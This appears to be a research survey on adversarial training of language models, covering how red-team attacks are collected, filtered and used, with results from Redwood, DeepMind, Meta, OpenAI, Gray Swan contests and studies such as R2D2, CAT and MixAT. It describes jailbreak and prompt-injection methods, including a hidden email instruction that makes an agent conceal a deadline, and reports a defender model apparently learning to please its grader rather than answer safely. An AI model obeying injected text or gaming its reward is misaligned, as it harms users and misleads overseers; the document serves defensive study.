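| Paid or volunteer red-teamers | high per attack | high, but people reuse tricks that work | high | good, if someone checks the results |
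| Prompted language models | low per attack | depends on the prompts | fairly high | uncertain, because rewording can remove the harm |
| Automatic search over text | much computation per attack | low | low, often gibberish | easy to enforce by rule |
| Live traffic | low, once a product is running | limited to what attackers already do | highest | attackers' powers are real, but success is often unclear |

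Human red-teaming at scale takes a lot of work. In an early effort at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected and released 38,961 attacks (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Meta used more than 350 people over several months to attack its Llama 2-Chat models. Even so, people tend to miss whole areas. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues found up to 195% more safety failures in longer conversations in other languages than in the usual single-message English tests (*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, 2025).

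Automatic search can swap single tokens or have a language model repeatedly rewrite the whole attack. Rewriting can need hundreds of runs per task, according to He and colleagues. That is acceptable for a test but too slow for collecting thousands of training attacks.

Live traffic shows what real attackers do, but developers can collect it only after release. Wallace and colleagues add that collections from people, prompted models and live products are all fairly small, so a model trained on them can learn to resist those particular attacks but remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore now also trains attacker models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for each successful attack.

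### An early test with paid attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit lab Redwood Research ran one of the first careful tests of adversarial training on language in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They chose a simple rule so that non-expert contractors could recognise a failure. The system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which must not introduce an injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

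A language model trained on fan fiction wrote the new sentences. A much smaller safety classifier gave each one an injury score, and the system threw out any sentence that scored above a cut-off. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier, so a failure meant that the classifier had let through a sentence containing an injury.

The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10% of which contained a new injury. Three rounds of attack followed:

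1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a website that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier failed to flag.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a new tool, which produced 4,904 examples. It highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most.

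After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They also updated the target partway through the first and third rounds, so contractors could not rely on the same tricks throughout.

They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
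| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, but the tool offset most of that increase. A contractor with the tool needed only slightly longer to beat the final classifier than an unaided contractor had needed to beat the original. The 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

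Adversarial training did not visibly help or harm performance on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a fresh sample of about 100,000 snippets. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

Ziegler and colleagues called the work exploratory. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. One story, for example, only implied that a character's father had died. The researchers still found snippets with direct injuries when they used the tool themselves. The doubled search times therefore show that borderline failures became harder for contractors to find, but they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would withstand a more skilled attacker. The researchers wanted stronger and more varied attacks, larger models and better ways to measure very rare failures. They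 had also tried to train a language model to write attacks, but its output was too repetitive.

### Models that write attacks

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had more success with an easier target in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They gave a large language model the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million questions. A chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

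The researchers then trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, and the share of questions that drew an offensive answer rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model kept asking what people would do if nobody could see them. A less aggressively trained version wrote questions that were about as varied and effective as those from the paid human attackers in an existing dataset.

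People and models also found different failures. The human attackers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the simple prompted model, so innocent questions can expose failures that a person trying to provoke the chatbot would miss. Perez and colleagues recommended using both human and model attackers.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, went further and trained the defender model as well. Working at Meta, they started with about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts and set roughly 700 aside for testing. They used the rest to teach an attacker model to write new prompts on a given topic in a given style. Each of four rounds then followed the same steps:

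1. The attacker model writes prompts similar to its previous successes.
2. The defender model answers them.
3. Two scoring models rate each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. The attacker model trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
5. The defender model trains on its own answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

On the test prompts, MART cut the share of answers that the safety scorer rated unsafe from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human judges saw a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Llama 2-Chat did better, at 4.2% by human judgement, but Meta had trained it with far more human red-teaming.

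The method produced fewer useful examples as the target model became safer. By the fourth round, only about 10% of the attacker model's new prompts got an unsafe answer, and Ge and colleagues stopped because they could no longer collect enough useful training data. They suspected that further gains would need human attackers or other kinds of attack.

They also tried token-by-token search in place of their attacker model. It beat every other method in the first round but lost its effectiveness once the defender model had trained on its attacks, probably because the strange strings it adds to a prompt are easy to recognise. Training on those strings also did little to defend against attacks in normal language.

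### Public contests

A contest can attract hundreds of attackers for a fixed sum of prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. The prize pool was $40,000, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, so each successful attack cost less than $5 in prize money, plus the cost of the organisers' work.

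Each contestant controlled one fixed piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email. They had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't, but they had only one message in which to succeed.

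Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred best to the other models, working 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers replayed them. None of the replayed attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a strong model therefore gains little from attacks written for weak ones.

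The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights. Gray Swan also uses its contests to build private tests. By November 2026, it had run 19 challenges on its Arena platform and collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its biggest contest so far, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. Contestants work in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent's actions cannot do real damage. The rules require a person to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Private contests, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements,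 sometimes use models without their safeguards.

Good contestants are getting harder to find. The best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. The company's online community has about 15,000 people, and the company has added training for beginners.

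### How collections go wrong

A large collection of attacks may contain only a few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how He and colleagues compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published tools that train attackers, by letting each attack the same small model. PISmith hijacked the model, making it carry out the attacker's task, on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. PISmith also produced more working attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

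The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The test was small and used tasks on which the untrained model had already failed, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of three other setups.

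He and colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on repetitive attacks may even do harm. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which adding attacks built on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

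Attacks collected from people also include near-duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but a later comparison by meaning found 63 successful attacks that were nearly identical. All came from one contestant, who had framed the task as a simulation with a fake control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so it belongs in a training set, but probably in fewer than 63 versions.

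Invalid attacks rely on powers that the threat model rules out. An attacker model that is allowed to edit a web page might instead rewrite the output format of the search tool, which no outsider could do. Training on such an attack could teach the defender model to distrust its own tools. Wallace and colleagues use both fixed rules and language models to reject invalid attacks, and give the attacker model no reward for them.

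People also often misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors submitted only snippets they believed to contain an injury, yet labellers found one in just 46% of the hand-written training examples. They found one in 21% of the paraphrases, presumably because GPT-3 often dropped the injury when rewording the story. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack snippets in the test data but on only 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Attackers look for borderline cases, which people disagree about most.

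Automated judges can also drift from human judgement during training. In MART, the safety scorer flagged almost twice as many of the original model's answers as people did. After four rounds, it flagged fewer than people did. The defender model had trained on answers that the scorer rated highly, so it had probably learned, in part, to score well rather than to answer safely. Ge and colleagues had included human judges to catch this problem, and found that people and the scorer still ranked the models they compared in much the same order.

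Contest organisers use stricter checks because money depends on the result. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model to check whether its reply hid that action. Gray Swan says the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed contestants' appeals by hand in an earlier contest. In another contest, Gray Swan required an attack to work in every test case, and only about 7% of submissions passed.

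Some collected attacks are plain harmful requests that the model would have answered without a jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a model's response to plain harmful requests from its resistance to jailbreaks, because a model can refuse plain requests well and still be easy to jailbreak. If a collection mixes plain requests with jailbreaks, the developer may mistake better refusal of plain requests for resistance to attack.

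### Filtering the collection

Filtering can remove a large part of a collection. *MTSA* (2025), for instance, started with 3,740 harmful requests from five public datasets and kept 2,073. A reasonable set of checks for each attack is:

1. Compare it with the threat model, and discard it if it needs powers the attacker would not have.
2. Send the same request without the attack. If the model still complies, move the request to the ordinary safety training data.
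3. Run the attack several times and record how often it works. An attack that works one time in five is still worth keeping, because a real attacker can retry.
4. Have a second judge confirm that the reply breaks a rule, and send disagreements to a person.
5. Group it with other attacks that use the same technique, and limit the number from each group.
6. Record its technique, topic, language, author and point of entry, such as a user's message or a web page.

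The second check must be adapted for indirect prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless. The developer removes the hidden instructions and checks that the agent no longer takes the harmful action.

### Holding out whole families

Splitting a collection of attacks at random can put near-copies of the same attack in both the training set and the held-out set, which the developer keeps only for testing. If a random fifth were held out, about 13 of the 63 near-copies from the contest would go into the held-out set and 50 into the training set. The model would probably resist those 13, but the developer would learn only that it recognises a template it has already seen.

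It is better to hold out whole families of attacks from training, such as every attack that uses fake reasoning or every attack in a particular language. The test then estimates how well the model handles techniques it was not trained on, which an inventive attacker will use. Ge and colleagues could not measure this with their own test prompts, which shared topics and styles with the training prompts. But they also tested on a separate collection from Anthropic, where the share of answers that human judges rated unsafe fell from 12.1% to 4.9%.

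Ziegler and colleagues got some evidence of this kind by adding one type of attack at a time to the training data. Classifiers trained only on hand-written examples and paraphrases already took longer to break with the rewriting tool, so some of the protection carried over to a method they hadn't trained on.

Attack families are hard to define. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest attacks into 27 strategies and found that the average attempt used about four. To hold out one strategy, a developer must remove every attack that uses it from the training data, even in combination with others. Researchers also draw up their own lists of strategies, as *AutoPI* points out, so an "unseen" family in one study may closely resemble a training family in another. Holding out every attack by certain attackers is a useful extra check, since four of the five main groups of near-identical attacks in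 the contest each came from a single contestant.

The drawback of holding out attack families is that the model does not learn from them. After testing, the developer can retrain on the full collection, but then has no unseen families left to test the final model on.

The split should come before any paraphrasing, so that each reworded attack stays on the same side as its original. Even then, a bug can put rewrites on the wrong side, as when Ziegler and colleagues' tool added 15 rewrites of validation snippets to the training data. They used the validation snippets to choose training settings, and fixing the bug did not change their choices.

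## Training the model on the attacks

The developer can see from a collected attack when the model fails, but still has to decide what it should have done. A customer might tell the bank's assistant that the bank has lifted its ban on investment advice, then ask which share to buy. Refusing is safe, but another reply might be just as safe and more useful. The developer also has to decide how to reward the chosen reply, how much ordinary work to mix into the training, and whether to attack the model through its input text or its internal numbers.

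### Choosing the target behaviour

A flat refusal is the simplest response to train. A developer can pair any number of attacks with the same one-sentence refusal, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, and can check the result automatically. But the customer gets nothing useful, and the model may learn to refuse a style of wording, as one version of Zephyr did with requests phrased as commands.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to give the most helpful answer that stays within the rules. The bank's assistant could explain how a share differs from a fund without recommending either. This goal suits requests that could come from a defender or an attacker, such as Amazon's request to fix some code. However, an attacker may be able to combine several acceptable partial answers into a forbidden one.

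A model can also learn to work out the right reply from written rules. Guan and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, describe this in *Deliberative Alignment*. Their method is for models that reason in text before they answer:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about them and answers.
2. A judge model keeps the examples that follow the rules.
3. The developer trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall them.
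4. In further training by reinforcement learning, a judge that can read the rules scores the model's answers. It does not see the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its real reasons.

Under this approach, the assistant might reason that a customer cannot change the bank's rules by saying the rules have changed. The main advantage is that this argument applies to many wordings of the attack. However, reasoning takes time on every request, and the rules may not cover the case.

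For direct prompt injection, the training target is more specific, because the model should obey the higher-ranking instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text from web pages and tools. The model was trained to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it was consistent with the higher ones, and otherwise to reply as if it had never seen the instruction. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training data, but the model's resistance to them still improved by over 30%.

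This target is hard to train because a failure can have several causes. If the operator asks for a difficult style of answer and the model gets it wrong after an attack, the attack may have worked or the task may have been too hard. A judge can also misread a subtle conflict, and the model may learn to refuse everything because refusals score well. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo and colleagues at OpenAI avoided these problems with very easy tasks that a short program can grade. For example, the operator's instruction might be to answer only "yes" or "no", while an attacker model writes user messages that try to get any other output. A refusal earns nothing because it is neither "yes" nor "no". Training GPT-5 Mini on such tasks raised its average score by about ten percentage points across 16 tests of whether it followed the right instruction. Some of the tests used kinds of attack not in the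 training data.

A developer can combine these targets. The bank's assistant could first reason that the customer's message does not outrank the bank's instructions, then give a partial answer.

### Supervised examples and rewards

In supervised training, the developer shows the model an attack followed by the target reply and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the target reply. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.22.

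Many methods also push down the probability of a known harmful reply. Researchers call the two parts the toward loss and the away loss. One version of the away loss is −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability of the harmful reply. This is 0.69 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.01, so its effect fades once the harmful reply is rare. Xhonneux and colleagues instead used ln(q), which falls without limit as q approaches zero. In their early experiments the away loss came to dominate, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. They fixed this by nearly switching off the away loss once it fell below a threshold. The resulting models balanced safety and usefulness better than those trained with −ln(1 − q).

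In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The grader's rule depends on the target behaviour:

| Target | Example of a reward |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 for refusing a forbidden request or answering an allowed one, otherwise 0 |
| Safe partial answer | helpfulness × safety: a useful, safe answer might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and a full but forbidden one 1 × 0 = 0 |
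| Reasoning from rules | a score from 0 to 1, from a judge model that has the rules in front of it |
| Higher-ranking instruction | 1 if a program confirms that the reply is only "yes" or "no", otherwise 0 |

Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer. Adding them would let a very helpful but unsafe answer score as well as a flat refusal.

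Supervised training is simpler and works well when one reply will do. Reinforcement learning is better when many different replies would be acceptable, but the model may learn to write replies that score well without being good, as probably happened in MART. A grader that is a program checking for "yes" or "no" is much harder to exploit this way than a model that judges helpfulness. Developers often use both methods, starting with supervised examples so that the model produces some good replies for the grader to reward.

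### Mixing in ordinary tasks

A model trained only on attacks can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so developers add ordinary tasks to the training data. In one version of their method, Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

Another way to preserve ordinary behaviour is to penalise the model for changing it. The developer gives the same harmless prompt to the original model and the one in training, compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token, and adds a penalty that grows with the difference. The standard measure of this difference is the KL divergence. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this penalty generally gave better results than mixing ordinary conversations into the training.

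Xhonneux and colleagues' other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary data at all. It measures how much training has changed the odds of the safe reply against the harmful one. Write h for the logarithm of that change, comparing the trained model under attack with the original model without an attack. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β (beta) at 0.25, the loss is zero when h is 2, which means the odds have risen to about 7.4 times their starting value. Increasing h further raises the loss, so training does not reward ever firmer refusals.

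None of these measures removes the cost to ordinary users entirely, and over-refusal remains the most common side effect of adversarial training.

### Attacks on the text

The most direct approach is to train on attacks written in real tokens. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, did this with a method they named R2D2. They used GCG, a white-box attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens to make a particular harmful reply more likely. Writing one such attack from scratch took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, far too long to repeat at every training step. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and went on improving them throughout training:

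1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each one against the current model with five rounds of token swaps.
3. Update the model to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, and train it on ordinary conversations in the same step.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The run consisted of 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100 chips. The researchers started from the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had built from the same base without adversarial training. The attack success rates below are the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

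| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, which explores many branches of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 stopped almost all of the attacks it had trained on, but only a few attacks that reworded the request in natural language. It did better against jailbreaks written by people, but much of that improvement may come from learning to refuse harmful requests in general, since Zephyr complied with about 65% of the same requests even without a jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks to get protection that carries over to new ones.

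### Attacks on the embeddings

A developer can avoid the slow search over tokens by attacking their embeddings instead. Xhonneux and colleagues' method with ordinary data, CAT, works like this:

1. Take a harmful request, a matching harmful reply and a refusal.
2. In ten small steps, shift the embeddings of the request in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely. For most models, each token may move by only 5% to 10% of the size of an average embedding.
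3. Keep the shift in place and update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations without any shift.

The researchers then attacked the trained models with real text. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of 40 harmful requests for which the attack worked.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
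|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 5% | 87.5% | 10% |

Training on shifts that correspond to no real text protected all four models against GCG, but it protected them much less reliably against rewriting. The difference between models probably depends partly on settings such as the size of the shift, which the researchers lacked the computing power to tune thoroughly.

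Ten attack steps may also be more than necessary. With a single, larger step, CAPO reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, about as much as the ten-step version did. But when the researchers put no limit on how far the attack could move the embeddings, it defeated every model. Only an attacker with access to the weights can carry out this kind of attack.

### Attacks on internal activations

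Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, to the next layer. Latent adversarial training attacks these activations directly. The idea is that later layers represent what a request means more than how it is worded, so one change to the activations may have the same effect as many different prompts.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this training to defend against failures without having to find the inputs that cause them. In their version, the attack only tries to make the correct reply less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the attack at a particular harmful reply instead:

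1. Take a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal.
2. Run the request through the model and add a small change to the activations at four layers spread through the network. The search for the change uses PGD and touches only the request's tokens, not those of the reply.
3. With the changes in place, update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
4. Use harmless conversations, or a penalty for drifting from the original model, to preserve ordinary behaviour.

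For jailbreaks, they added this to the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues. The next table gives their results on Llama 2 7B chat as the share of attacks that an automatic grader marked successful. For prefilled replies, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. The last column counts passes through the model, with refusal training alone set to 1.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilled reply | GCG | Computation |
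|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | – |
| Refusals, no attacks | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 1 |
| Refusals with R2D2 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 6,558 |
| Refusals with embedding attacks | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 9 |
| Refusals with embedding and activation attacks | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 9 |

The embedding attacks account for nearly all of the improvement. Attacking the activations as well made a small further difference, which for PAIR is within the margin of error. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the "successes" their grader counted may have been false alarms, so the true rates could be lower throughout. On Llama 3 8B, the full method reduced the success rate of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3% and of prefilled replies from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak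 this model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a history question for school.

Sheshadri and colleagues found stronger evidence for attacking activations in experiments on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, usually because someone has tampered with its training data. A developer who does not know the phrase cannot put it in the training set. The researchers took five models with known backdoors and tried to remove the backdoors without using the triggers. They used another model to score the replies, with higher scores for safer replies. With the trigger present, the average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after ordinary training on preferred replies, and 1.9 after the same training with attacks on the activations. The models' average without any trigger had been about 2.2, so the backdoors had largely stopped working. The developer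 still needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour, because the attack has to target it.

All of these models had fewer than 10 billion weights. The researchers also found the method hard to tune, with results that depended on the choice of data, layers and size of the change.

### Combining rewritten prompts with embedding attacks

R2D2 and embedding attacks both leave gaps where an attacker rewrites the whole request. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tried to close them by starting the embedding attack from a request that is already a jailbreak attempt:

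1. For about half of the training batches, have a language model rewrite the harmful requests using persuasion techniques drawn at random from a list of 40. Leave the requests in the other batches plain.
2. Shift the embeddings to make the harmful reply more likely, as in CAT.
3. Update the model with the toward and away losses, and with ordinary conversations.

Training then covers small shifts around a realistic attack as well as around a plain request. The researchers tested models trained with several methods on the same 40 harmful requests, which they used only for testing. They measured the success rate of each attack and the share of requests for which at least one of seven attack methods worked, from plain asking to GCG. The second figure is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve, because such a person will try another method when one fails.

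| Training on Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | At least one method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | $20 |
| Activation attacks | 45% | 85% | 97.5% | $8 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | $80 |

Testing against a single attack makes the older methods look much better than they are. R2D2 blocked every GCG attack, but at least one other attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests. With MixAT, attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests, or six out of 40. MixAT did similarly well on larger models. On Qwen2.5 32B, it reduced the share from 100% to 7.5%, and the training cost $53.

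Training on activation attacks probably works better than its score suggests, because Dékány and colleagues had to train that model themselves and struggled to find good settings. On Llama 3 8B, where they could test the version that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, the share was 40%, compared with 25% for MixAT and 82.5% for CAT.

Results for the same model can also differ a lot between studies. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 in 48% of test cases in *HarmBench* but in 7.5% here. One likely reason is the markers in a chat model's input that show where a user's message begins. With these markers, R2D2 refuses most requests, including harmless ones.

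Comparisons of computing requirements need similar care. Xhonneux and colleagues arrived at their figure of 299 times less computation by assuming that R2D2 ran 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each. With the 500 updates and eight attacks that *HarmBench* describes, the same method gives a gap of about 19-fold. Dékány and colleagues' prices imply a gap of roughly tenfold. Embedding attacks clearly need less computation, but probably not hundreds of times less. All of these costs are trivial for a company that trains large models, though they exclude preparing the data and testing the result.

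Further experiments in *MixAT* show which parts of the method matter:

- Training only on the rewritten requests, without embedding attacks, left 77.5% of requests open to at least one method on Zephyr.
- Alternating between rewritten requests and embedding attacks, without applying one on top of the other, left 22.5%. That is only three requests more than MixAT, but the same comparison on Llama 3 gave 37.5% against 25%.
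- Preparing every attack in advance against the original model, and not against the model as it changed, raised the share on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%. It roughly doubled on Zephyr too.

The last result matters most for a developer with a fixed collection of attacks. The collection becomes less useful during training because the model soon learns to resist its attacks.

MixAT also lets the developer adjust the strength of the training afterwards. The researchers left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, a common technique called LoRA. Multiplying these additions by a number between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness. With a number above 1, the model began to refuse too much.

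The attacks used to test MixAT are still fairly similar to those used to train it. PAIR and TAP both rewrite requests in natural language, as the training attacks do, and GCG, the least similar attack, remained the most successful against Zephyr. Attacks redesigned around a particular defence usually do better than any of these standard ones.

### Why short attacks and small shifts might be enough

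Two mathematical results help explain why training on attacks that take little compute can protect against attacks that take much more. Both concern a linear transformer, a much simpler version of the design behind real language models that can be analysed exactly. Its prompt contains worked examples, each an input with its answer, and all the answers follow the same hidden linear rule. The network has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input.

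Fu, Ding and colleagues, in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, let the attacker corrupt some of the examples in the prompt. The number of corrupted examples plays the role of the length of the string that GCG adds to a request. They proved an upper limit on the trained network's error under attack, which depends on the ratio

√(attack length in use) / (attack length in training)

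Suppose a developer trains on attacks of length 20. The ratio is 0.5 for an attack of length 100 and 1 for an attack of length 400. If attackers make their strings four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to restore the old ratio. Searching for long strings takes far more computation, so this would save the developer a good deal of it.

Fu and colleagues also trained real open-weight language models on strings of different lengths and attacked them with strings of other lengths. Attack success rates rose with the ratio, as the theory suggests. But the theorem gives only a proportion, so it does not show that length 20 is enough for any particular model. It also covers only added strings, so it does not imply that training on short conversations would protect a model against a long conversation that gradually persuades it.

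The other result, from April 2026, concerns embedding attacks. Each token has a fixed embedding, so replacing one token with another shifts the model's input from one embedding to the other. Training on shifts in every harmful direction might therefore cover the shifts that real text can cause. In the simplified setting, the upper limit on the error under text attacks provably falls as the developer allows larger shifts in training.

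The limit also depends on the table that converts tokens into embeddings. The table can stretch some changes and shrink others, and its singular values measure by how much. Adding a term based on these values to the training loss gave real language models a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and remaining useful. This is some evidence that the theory applies beyond the toy problem.

The proof explains why training on embedding attacks helps at all, but not why such small attacks help as much as they do. In practice, developers allow shifts of only a few per cent of an embedding's size, and replacing a word probably moves the embedding much further. Larger shifts would cover more real attacks, but in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments they also made the models less useful.

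### Model size and computing power

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion weights within six families and found no clear relation between size and the attack success rate. The rate differed widely between families, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters much more than how big it is.

Howe and colleagues compared models of many sizes more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly using simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training, but when trained this way they needed fewer attacks to reach a given level of robustness. However, each training example takes more computation on a larger model, and this outweighed the saving, so small models reached the same level with less computation overall.

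Attacks also succeeded more often the more computation they used, with no sudden point at which they began or stopped working. This held for both adversarially trained and ordinary models. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they tested, the attacker gained more from extra computation than the defender did. If a defender matched each increase in the attacker's computation, attacks would still succeed more often. The trend was more favourable to the defender for larger models, and they think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if it continues.

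That is a long extrapolation from classification to chatbots and agents. The comparison also ignores that the developer of a live product trains the model once for all its users, while each attacker has to work separately unless they share what they find. An operator can also limit how many attempts an attacker makes, which a test with open access to the model does not account for.

### Training too close to the test

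More computing power will not help much if a model learns the wrong lesson from its training examples. Some evidence on this comes from alignment training, which aims to give a model good values in general and not only resistance to attacks. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic worked with older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in a test that used fictional ethical dilemmas. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour.

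Training that resembled the test less worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though somebody else had to make the choice in the training examples. Training on documents that explain how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

This experiment did not include attacks on the model, so it does not show that explanations stop jailbreaks. But the same thing could happen with attacks, since a model can learn to recognise familiar prompts. If so, examples that explain why a request breaks the rules might generalise better than more copies of the attack. Training a model to reason from written rules is based on the same idea.

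## Training an attacker and a defender together

A model is most likely to memorise familiar prompts when its training attacks never change. Once it resists every attack in a fixed set, more training on that set teaches it little, and it can still fall for an attack that nobody collected. Dékány and colleagues found partial support for this with MixAT, which worked much better when its attacks were updated as the model changed.

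Self-play lets the attacks change as well. A model learns by competing against itself or against other models that are learning at the same time, as programs have done to master chess and Go. In adversarial training, the attacker model earns a reward for making the defender model fail, and the defender earns one for resisting while still doing its job, so an improvement in either model gives the other something new to learn.

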